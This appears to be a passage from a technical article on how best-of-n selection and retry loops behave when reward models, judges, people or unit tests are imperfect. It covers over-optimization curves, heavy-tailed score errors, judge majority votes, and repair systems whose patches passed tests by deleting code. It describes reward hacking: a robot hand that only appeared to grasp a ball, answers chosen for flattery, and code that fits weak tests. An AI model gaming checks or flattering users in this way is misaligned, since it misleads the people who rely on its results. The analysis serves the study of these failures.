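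Because tasks vary in difficulty, the number of attempts before the verifier accepts one is evidence about whether the accepted answer is correct. If the user already knows how hard the task is for the model, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is a/s whether the verifier accepts the first attempt or the hundredth. But users rarely know this, and a long run of rejections suggests that the task is one where correct answers are rare and most accepted answers are false positives.

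Suppose half of a user's tasks have a success rate of 1 in 20 and half have a rate of 1 in 1,000, with the same verifier as before. An answer accepted on the first attempt has a 57% chance of being correct. The chance falls to 43% on the 20th attempt, 20% on the 50th and 6% on the 100th, because most of the tasks still running by then are ones the model can hardly solve. Iyengar tested a planner that works on similar reasoning. After each rejection, it revises its estimate of the model's success rate on the task and makes its next attempt where a correct acceptance is most likely for the cost.

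A long run of rejections can make the answer that is finally accepted more trustworthy. If tasks are equally difficult but some have stricter tests, a long run suggests a strict test, which is less likely to accept a wrong answer. A long run is most reason to suspect a false positive when difficulty varies widely across tasks and the tests' false-positive rate varies little.

### A score that makes mistakes

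With best-of-n, more attempts can make the result worse, even when the score is a good guide to ordinary answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers.

| Answer | Probability in one attempt | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score combines real quality with a spurious feature that answer C has in abundance. In the base distribution the score and the quality have a correlation of 0.88, because C is rare and the score correctly places A above B. Best-of-n returns C whenever it appears, A if A appears and C doesn't, and B only if every attempt is B. The average quality is therefore

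0.4 + 0.5·0.98ⁿ − 0.3·0.49ⁿ

The average rises from 0.74 with one attempt to a peak of 0.84 with four, as A displaces B. C then starts to displace A, and the average falls below its starting value by 19 attempts, reaches 0.54 by 64, and eventually approaches 0.4. The score of the chosen answer rises throughout.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a general formula for this effect. Let Q(u) be the average quality of answers with score rank u. Because the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the average quality under best-of-n is

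V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

with u running from 0 to 1. With 64 answers, half of this weight falls on roughly the top 1% of scores. A test of how well a score sorts typical answers therefore reveals little about what best-of-n will return. The formula also shows that only the ranking matters, so stretching or compressing the scores without changing their order makes no difference.

#### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

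If the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of a score's excess over the mean reflects true quality. Best-of-64 raises the score by about 3.3 standard deviations of quality, of which about 1.7 are real improvement and the rest is error. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare such overestimates to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. True quality still improves as n grows, but by less than the score does.

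The result is different if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. An exceptional score can come from high quality or from a large error, and the shape of the error's tail determines which is more plausible.

An answer that scores 10 has an error of 10 if its quality is 0, and an error of 9 if its quality is 1. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the score is strong evidence of quality. If the density of errors instead falls as the fourth power of their size, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely. For a score of 100, that ratio drops to 1.04, so under this distribution higher scores are weaker evidence of quality.

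Kwa and colleagues proved two results about selecting at random among answers whose score exceeds a threshold, which is what a retry loop does when its pass mark is a score. If the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavy tail, much heavier than that of quality, then raising the threshold without limit brings average quality back to that of the base distribution, so the user gains nothing from the higher scores. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is still independent but its tail falls off faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality rises without limit as the threshold does.

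Gui and colleagues studied best-of-n in the more realistic case where quality has a maximum, as when a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. They also covered errors with intermediate tails, such as the Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially.

| Error, independent of quality | Average quality as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
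| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t or Pareto | Eventually returns to the base average |

The plateau can be low. Suppose 5% of attempts are correct, a correct answer earns one extra point, and the Laplace error has a scale of one point. Even unlimited attempts can then multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most e, which gives a success rate of 12.5%. With normal errors there is no such limit, but progress becomes extremely slow. When quality varies continuously, the remaining shortfall typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log n).

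Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails, though they couldn't rule out rare inputs with extreme scores. When a score has a heavy tail, some models can in theory reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying almost zero nats from the base distribution, by very occasionally producing an extremely high-scoring answer. Best-of-n can't concentrate on such answers because it can multiply their probability by at most n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of scores, including some heavy-tailed ones, the increase under best-of-n is limited to a power of log n. This limits how inflated the score can become but doesn't guarantee that quality rises with it.

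#### When bad answers have larger errors

The reassuring result for normal errors depends on their being independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the score is correct on average at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The score has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for middling answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, and no errors for the rest. Excellent answers get scores equal to their quality, but among the highest scores they are outnumbered by middling answers with large positive errors. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the answers that pass levels off instead of rising without limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, the base average, but it is 1, because the middling answers with quality closest to 1 need the smallest errors to pass.

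Gui and colleagues prove that if the score's errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on answer quality, then as n grows, best-of-n ends up returning answers of whatever quality has the widest spread of errors. If poor answers have the widest spread, the result is worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations of this case, more attempts eventually reduced quality even though the score ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

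This kind of error seems plausible for language models. A reward model may score ordinary good answers consistently but score bad ones erratically, since some bad answers are confident, well formatted and wrong. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence of this general kind may explain why researchers have seen quality fall under heavy optimization even though reward models appear to have light tails.

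For answers that are simply right or wrong, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means m₁ for correct answers and m₂ for wrong ones, and standard deviations d₁ and d₂. With few attempts, the group with the higher mean tends to win. With many, the group with the wider spread does. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

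n* = exp( (m₁ − m₂)² / (2·(d₂ − d₁)²) )

This formula approximates the number of attempts at which the highest score among wrong answers overtakes the highest among correct ones, which is not exactly the number of attempts that works best. The result is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 attempts. If it is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000. Testing on random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer would barely distinguish these two cases, because the correct answer would score higher 71% of the time in the first and 73% in the second.

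#### How often quality can change direction

In the example with answers A, B and C, average quality rose and then fell. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that average true reward changes direction at most once as n increases.

The theorem makes three main assumptions. First, every answer has a distinct score, so ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Second, the true reward is bounded. Third, increasing n shifts probability towards higher ranks in a way that meets two conditions. For any two values of n, the ratio of the larger one's density to the smaller one's increases with the rank u. The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with n also increases with u. Best-of-n meets both conditions, since the ratio is proportional to a positive power of u and the rate of change is 1/n + log u.

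Quality can then change in four ways as the number of samples grows: it can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues call a rise followed by a fall reward hacking, and its peak the hacking threshold. The model of Yano and colleagues produces the same four patterns where answers are either right or wrong. In that model, quality initially rises if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, and the tails of the score distributions determine whether it eventually rises or falls.

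As stated, however, the theorem is too broad. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1 if its score falls between the 30th and 50th percentiles or between the 97th and 98th, and 0 otherwise. Average quality then falls from 0.21 with one attempt to 0.07 with seven, rises to 0.15 with 40, and falls again towards zero, so it has two turning points. Gui and colleagues prove a version that avoids this problem. They show that the curve of average quality against n has no more turning points than Q(u), the curve of average quality against score rank. Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds whenever average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

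If quality has a single peak, a developer can raise n until measured quality first drops and then stop, because no larger n will do better. Khalaf and colleagues give an equation for the threshold, which a developer can solve with a sample of answers whose true quality is known. They also propose gentler selection rules. But average quality over many prompts can have several peaks even if each prompt has only one, for example when easy prompts peak at a small n and hard prompts at a large one.

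Quality that is still rising with n at the end of a test may fall at larger n. Best-of-n is sensitive mainly to the top 1/n of scores. A fault that affects only the top one in 100,000 scores can change average quality by at most 0.1% of the range between the worst and best answers at n = 100, but it can dominate the result at n = 100,000. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, errors with very heavy tails made quality decline well before 512 attempts. With a milder heavy-tailed error, a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall.

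## Experiments with learned scores, model judges and people

Mathematics can describe how selection on a faulty score goes wrong, but experiments are needed to measure how faulty real scores are. These experiments need a second measure of quality that is not used in the selection. For mathematics problems, this can be the known answer. For open-ended requests, it is normally people's opinions, which are expensive to collect in large numbers.

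### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It scored pairs of answers to ordinary written instructions and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. A version of GPT-3 then wrote many answers to each instruction, a small reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer. The small model's score was the proxy, and the gold model's score stood in for the goal.

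As n increased, the proxy score of the selected answers kept rising, while their gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, the gold score under best-of-n followed the formula

R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

where R is the average gain over a single unselected answer. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast further selection erodes the improvement. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then tested it with 60,000, and its prediction held up.

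The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. Because d is the square root of the number of nats, losing the whole gain takes four times as many nats as reaching the peak, and under best-of-n the number of nats grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak comes at 64 answers, the formula gives three quarters of the maximum gain at five answers, 87% of it at 1,000, and none at almost 900,000. With a reward model like this, drawing somewhat too many answers wastes computing time but does little harm to quality.

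Larger reward models reached higher peaks and lost less afterwards, and α and β changed roughly in line with the logarithm of model size. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference.

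Gao and colleagues also replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence that a better answering model neither prevents over-optimization nor makes it start sooner.

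If the proxy's errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In other experiments with the same kind of instructions, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

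The experiment can't measure how far the gold model departs from what people want. If human labellers prefer answers that only look correct, a reward model trained on their choices will probably do the same, and the experiment will count those answers as good. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, so they may have shared some errors that the experiment couldn't detect. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. The results are now mainly of historical interest, and the rise and fall of the curve is more likely to apply to current systems than any particular number.

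In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate people who answered questions with a text-based web browser, then used a reward model to select the best of n answers. Human judges preferred the selected answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answer on Reddit 69% of the time.

A model that only imitates its demonstrators is unlikely to beat them, so selection probably accounts for much of this result. OpenAI reported that the best-of-64 version outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 applied at most 3.2 nats of selection and left the model's weights unchanged, so selection alone can have a strong effect, in this case a good one by the judges' standards.

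### Where true quality turned down

Khalaf and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with public models in 2025. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement among people. Gold scores again rose and then fell in some runs. When a proxy conflicted with the gold model from the start, it was best not to use selection.

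A more artificial test used 60,000 generated summaries of one Reddit post and deliberately reversed the relation between proxy and quality among the top-scoring ones. Quality still began to fall when the reversal affected only the top 5%. This is unsurprising, since 50 random summaries have a 92% chance of including at least one from that top 5%.

Experiments don't need a gold model when the problems have known answers. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer questions from three standard tests. GSM8K contains elementary-school mathematics problems, MATH contains much harder ones, and the MMLU questions covered mathematics and chemistry. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy, compared with a single answer, when each of four reward models chose the best of 8,192 answers.

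| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

OASST's effects on MMLU and MATH are about the same size as their margins of error, but it clearly did harm on GSM8K, where accuracy first rose with n and then fell. The three larger reward models still helped at 8,192 answers, so a very large n is not harmful in itself. Model size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Llama-RM did much better on MATH than the larger ArmoRM.

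Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used OASST to choose among up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.3% at the best n to 71.5% at 512. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. The largest drop was on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, where accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

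One example from these experiments shows what OASST rewarded. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. The answer that OASST ranked first out of 1,000 used numbered steps but took half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's, and so gave 50. On another problem, OASST ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of 1,000. The top-ranked wrong answer also didn't give its final number in the required format, so part of the measured decline may come from formatting rather than worse reasoning.

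OASST is a small and fairly old reward model, and a broader survey found fewer failures. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 answers per prompt. Selection clearly lowered accuracy in only four of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two answers and fell by 5.9 percentage points by 32. With the other three models, selection lowered accuracy from the start. By 32 answers, accuracy was below that of a single answer by 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. Nemotron-340B has 340 billion parameters, so a very large reward model can also fail.

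In a second experiment, four reward models chose among up to 256 answers to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems. Gui and colleagues found no statistically supported decline in accuracy as the number of answers grew when the reward models received the question and answer in the normal way. When they gave the Tulu-3 8B reward model only the answer, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at four answers and then fell by six points. Hiding the question while keeping the usual conversation format caused no clear decline, so the change of format seems to have been partly responsible for the drop. A developer who tests a reward model in one format therefore can't assume it will be equally reliable in another.

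The contrast with the declines on GSM8K probably reflects differences in the reward models and the smaller maximum n. Yano and colleagues used a much larger n, sampling 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. They scored the answers with six reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. As n grew, accuracy often levelled off and sometimes fell, while coverage kept rising. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers were often more widely spread. According to their theory, if both sets of scores are normally distributed, this wider spread means that a wrong answer will eventually get the highest score as n increases. In practice, the extra spread could come from very low scores, which best-of-n ignores, so a wider spread suggests that accuracy may fall but doesn't prove that it will.

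#### A robot with a flawed simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied best-of-n selection to a simulated robot controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Every five control steps, the model proposed n short sequences of movements, and a verifier simulated each one and scored it for progress and safety. The experimenters deliberately introduced errors into the verifier's simulations, either misplacing objects by around ten centimetres or making the arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

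Across all 60 test cases, the flawed verifiers still helped. Raising n from 1 to 75 increased the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, while an accurate verifier raised it to 49.8%. The share of episodes with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, or to 4.5% with the accurate verifier. The verifiers' errors therefore eliminated about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in safety violations.

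Some results ran against the average. With the over-responsive arm, safe completion on one group of tasks involving people fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, a drop of six episodes out of 50, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it showed the effect strongly.

Their count of individual decisions is better evidence of the mechanism. Using situations saved from earlier runs, they had a verifier with errors in its object positions choose only among movements it predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that actually broke a safety rule rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A safety filter based on the same predictions can't catch these actions. The errors can also build up, because one episode can involve 40 successive choices. With 75 candidates for each choice, selection could apply up to about 130 nats to the whole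 trajectory, far more than in any experiment that chooses once among complete answers.

### Model judges and majority votes

A language model used as a judge can accept or reject answers that no simple program could check. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight such judges to measure how reliable they are on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta. On MATH-500, a judge picked at random accepted 93% of correct answers but also 51% of wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

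A majority vote among several judges would remove most of these errors if the judges made them independently, but it strengthens whatever opinion most judges already hold. If six of the eight judges would accept a wrong answer, a randomly chosen judge accepts it 75% of the time, while a majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepts it 95% of the time. If only two would accept it, the vote reduces its chance of acceptance from 25% to 5%.

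Extra calls lower the precision ceiling if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied false acceptances by 1.052 and true acceptances by 1.026. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, although its average hardly changed. The overall success rate changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, so most of the extra computing was wasted.

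The same judges were more useful together on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Nine calls reduced false acceptances by a quarter and increased true acceptances by 7%. The precision ceiling rose on 86% of the questions. With 64 answers to choose from, the success rate rose by 4.8 points. The value of additional judgments so depends on whether most judges make the same mistake. A developer can measure this on a sample of answers known to be right or wrong.

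The best kind of verifier can also vary by task. Iyengar compared the judges with Weaver, a system that combines the outputs of many weaker verifiers into one score. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score succeeded on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, depending on the number of answers, while the judges reached about 81%. On GPQA, the same method succeeded about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

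A fixed pass mark in a retry loop may become too lenient when the developer switches to a stronger language model. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. With 16 of 19 reward models, the stronger model's wrong answers passed a fixed mark more often. Resetting the mark for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, removed this pattern.

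Another approach replaces the judge with a vote. The system samples many answers and returns the most common one, using popularity as a proxy for correctness. This can work well when correct answers agree and mistakes are scattered. But if a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a large vote will nearly always return the wrong one, so voting does worse than a single attempt.

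On the 128 MATH problems mentioned earlier, majority voting raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's success rate from 27% to about 43%, where it levelled off, while coverage reached 98%. With thousands of votes, the winner is almost always the answer the model is most likely to give, and on more than half of the problems that answer was wrong. On most of those problems, the model gave the correct answer at least once, but less often than a wrong one. Voting discards rare answers even when they are correct, though this also protects it from the best-of-n error of choosing a rare wrong answer with an inflated score.

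### People as verifiers

There is little direct evidence on how well a retry loop works when the verifier is a person pressing "regenerate". Studies of human preference more often ask people which of two answers is better, which doesn't show what happens after a long series of rejections. An informative experiment would record the answers each user rejects, then ask independent experts to grade the first answer and the one the user accepts.

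The WebGPT result is better evidence of approval than of accuracy, because people preferred the selected answers and the reward model was trained to predict that kind of preference. Nakano and colleagues had the model collect references as it browsed, to help people judge whether its answers were factually accurate. Checking the references makes a user a better verifier, but if the user only notices that an answer has some, repeated attempts could favour references that merely look convincing.

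Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Even without training, a loop that retried until the same observers approved would have favoured this trick whenever it turned up among the attempts, because the observers judged by appearance.

Approval could favour flattery in a similar way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. The model points out the flaw in 90% of its answers and praises the plan in the other 10%. The user is satisfied with 80% of the flattering answers but only 10% of the critical ones. If the user retries until satisfied, they will need about six attempts on average, and the accepted answer will be flattering 47% of the time. This happens even though the model still flatters in only 10% of its answers and the user may not have been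 looking for praise. How strong the effect is in practice depends on the two acceptance rates, which experiments with real users would have to measure.

People's standards may also change as they review drafts. A tired user might accept a twentieth draft that they would have rejected at the start, and another user might learn enough from early drafts to spot mistakes in later ones. The formulas that assume a verifier has fixed error rates don't cover either case.

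When a model repeatedly revises its answer against a judge's score, it can see earlier verdicts and respond to them. In the best-of-n experiments, the score didn't influence how the model wrote its answers, so the turning points in those experiments can't show how many rounds of revision are safe. There is less evidence on this kind of revision than on best-of-n.

Iyengar's data do point to a risk in switching judges between rounds. Suppose only one of the eight judges would accept a certain wrong answer, and the loop sends each revision to a judge chosen at random. Even if the revisions change nothing important, the answer has a 74% chance of being accepted within ten rounds. Using the same judge every time would prevent this if its verdicts were consistent. But the model could still learn from that judge's comments what the judge rewards, which may have as much to do with presentation as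 with correctness. OASST, for example, preferred the neatly numbered wrong answer about laundry.

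## Experiments that resample code until unit tests pass

A loop that writes code can check the code by running it, so it doesn't have to rely on a learned score or a person's opinion. Unit tests run small parts of a program on chosen inputs and check the results. Experimenters can count the false positives by running the accepted code on tests that the loop never used. Researchers were building and checking such loops before language models could write useful programs.

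### Automated repair before language models

GenProg, from the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico, looked for bug fixes by trial and error. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) tested it on 105 defects in eight open-source C programs. Each defect made at least one test fail. GenProg started with a population of random patches, each a small set of code changes. In each round it favoured the patches that passed more tests, combined them in pairs and changed them again at random. A change could delete a statement, insert a copy of one from elsewhere in the program, or replace one statement with another. The loop stopped when a patch passed every test. Le Goues and colleagues reported repairs for 55 of the defects, at about $7 each.

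*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the 414 patches behind this result. Only 110 produced the right output on every input in the test suite. The other 304 passed because of faults in the testing code. Most of the tests for libtiff, an image library, checked only that the program exited with code 0, which usually signals success, and not that it produced the right image. For the PHP programming language, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could crash the script. GenProg counted the crash as a pass.

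Only five of the 414 patches were correct, and they fixed two of the 105 defects. For each wrong patch that passed the tests, Qi and colleagues wrote a new test that exposed the fault, so their verdicts don't depend on opinion.

Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed, 104 had the same effect as deleting a line or block of code or leaving a function early. Often only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature was enough to pass. In libtiff, GenProg's patches removed a faulty check for integer overflow (a number too large for its storage), which reopened a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code. Other patches left programs unable to do routine work, such as decompressing files. GenProg chose deletion for a third of its random changes, and correct repairs were rare or absent among its candidates, so a loop that accepts both will mostly return deletions.

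Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair program that can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed all the tests for 27 defects, a quarter of the total, and correct patches for three. GenProg found patches that passed all the tests for 18 defects and correct patches for two. Passing those tests is therefore weak evidence that a patch repairs the defect.

Better tests did not lead GenProg to produce better patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the testing code, added tests that caught the wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added a test for each of those defects, it produced no patches. A stricter verifier can't select correct answers that the generator never produces, though in this case it did replace false positives with visible failures.

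GenProg's search may also have been poor. It was meant to improve patches gradually, but most defects made only one test fail, so the score could not distinguish a nearly correct patch from one that did nothing. Qi and colleagues point out that such a search can easily become random, which would make GenProg closer to a plain retry loop than to an evolutionary search.

Other studies of repair programs found the same problem. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports that only 11 of 84 patches that passed their tests were correct. According to *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019), a study of two sets of C programs found that 73% to 81% of patches fitted the tests without fixing the bug. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues criticized earlier evaluations for judging patches with the same tests that guided the search. Using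 separate tests, they found that automated repair made programs perform worse.

### HumanEval with a second set of tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University applied this design to language models. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and MBPP, a larger set of simple ones. Other researchers had published extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests for the same problems. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to check whether accepted programs were correct.

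The models ranged from small ones such as Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o. Each generated at least 200 programs for every HumanEval problem and about 50 for every MBPP problem. Stroebl and colleagues left out problems with inconsistent tests, including 28 from MBPP on which every accepted program from every model failed the extended tests. That pattern suggested a fault in the extended tests, and the researchers traced most of the pattern to such a fault.

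A model's precision ceiling is its accuracy with unlimited attempts, averaged over the problems. Models that were less accurate in a single attempt also had lower estimated ceilings, and the relationship was nearly linear across several families of models. For some weak models, the estimated ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt, so no number of retries would let them match it.

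The effect came largely from problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems that remained, more than 10% of accepted programs were wrong. The difference between weak and strong models was larger on these problems than overall.

The ceilings for the weakest models are uncertain because on some problems none of their programs passed even the original tests. Command Light, a small model from Cohere, failed all 1,000 attempts on many problems. Stroebl and colleagues therefore also calculated an upper limit by assuming that any program eventually accepted on these problems would be correct, and a lower limit by assuming it would be incorrect.

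The false positives that Stroebl and colleagues examined look like ordinary mistakes. One problem was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted each number to an integer, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers. Another problem was to sort number words such as "three" and "one". The model's solution dropped repeated words but still passed the original tests. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs. Stroebl and colleagues looked closely at only ten examples, so they could have missed rarer kinds, such as hard-coded outputs. But the examples show that a loop can favour wrong answers even when no model is exploiting the tests.

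The false positives also had worse style. In a separate experiment, the prompts asked for a particular naming style, short lines and functions, or a comment on every line. False positives, which passed only the original tests, followed these instructions less often than correct programs did, for every model and every instruction. Some of this difference may come from the problems rather than the programs, since false positives were concentrated on problems with weak tests. Still, a user who accepts any program that passes the tests may get code that is both wrong and harder to read.

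### The cost of a false positive

Counting only correct answers makes extra attempts look harmless. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each loop one point for returning a correct program, zero for returning none, and a penalty for returning a wrong one. They tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points and replayed the stored attempts in 1,000 random orders.

The best limit on attempts was often below ten, even though attempts were free. With a penalty of four points, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. For the Code Llama and Cohere models, false positives became more common only slowly as attempts increased, so their best limits were much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this difference between models.

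They also built a simplified model that shows where the limit comes from. Using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, it assumes that 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% chance of success in one attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. In the model, the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. The figures below are calculated from these values.

| Attempt | Problems still without an accepted program | Share of these that are hard | Correct programs accepted for each wrong one |
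|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 12% | over 99% | 0.6 |

Another attempt is worth making only if the number in the last column is greater than the penalty for a wrong program. With a penalty of one point, the loop should stop after two attempts. With a penalty of two or four, it should make only one, and with ten, none. The last column levels off at about 0.6, so extra attempts always help if the penalty is lower than that.

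The right penalty for a false positive depends on how the code will be used. A programmer who will read the code anyway may lose little from one, but a hidden bug in security software could do far more harm than a correct program would do good. The experiment doesn't show which penalties are realistic.

### Stronger models and the same tests

GPT-4o, the strongest of these models, is far behind current systems, which rarely fail on problems as short as HumanEval's. Whether false positives matter less as models improve depends on which rate one measures.

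Stroebl and colleagues found that stronger models had a smaller share of wrong programs among those the tests accepted. In 2026, however, Iyengar found that the tests accepted a larger share of stronger models' wrong programs. On HumanEval+, the tests accepted 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. Ranking 17 models by this rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97. On MBPP+, the correlation across ten models was 0.95.

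Both findings can be true. In the table below, the success rates of 10% and 85% are invented, and the acceptance rates for wrong programs are those of Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs in 10,000 attempts | 1,000 | 8,500 |
| Wrong programs | 9,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of wrong programs that the tests accept | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 135 | 465 |
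| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 5% |

The strong model's accepted programs are more reliable because it writes so few wrong ones, not because the tests are better at catching them. Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 67 for the weak model, but by only about three for the strong model.

A likely explanation is that weak models often write programs that fail on almost any input, whereas a strong model's mistakes tend to involve unusual cases that a short test suite omits. Ambiguous problems may also contribute. Stroebl and colleagues note that HumanEval often doesn't specify what a program should do with unusual inputs, such as an empty list. Some of the few strong-model programs counted as wrong could follow a reasonable reading of the problem that the extended tests reject.

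The HumanEval+ and MBPP+ results are not independent evidence, though Iyengar describes them as a replication, because they use the programs and verdicts that Stroebl and colleagues released. They also measure a different rate. The result for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, is more independent. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs by three models, using the tests published with each problem as the verifier and the full set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Wrong programs from stronger models again passed the verifier more often than those from weaker models.

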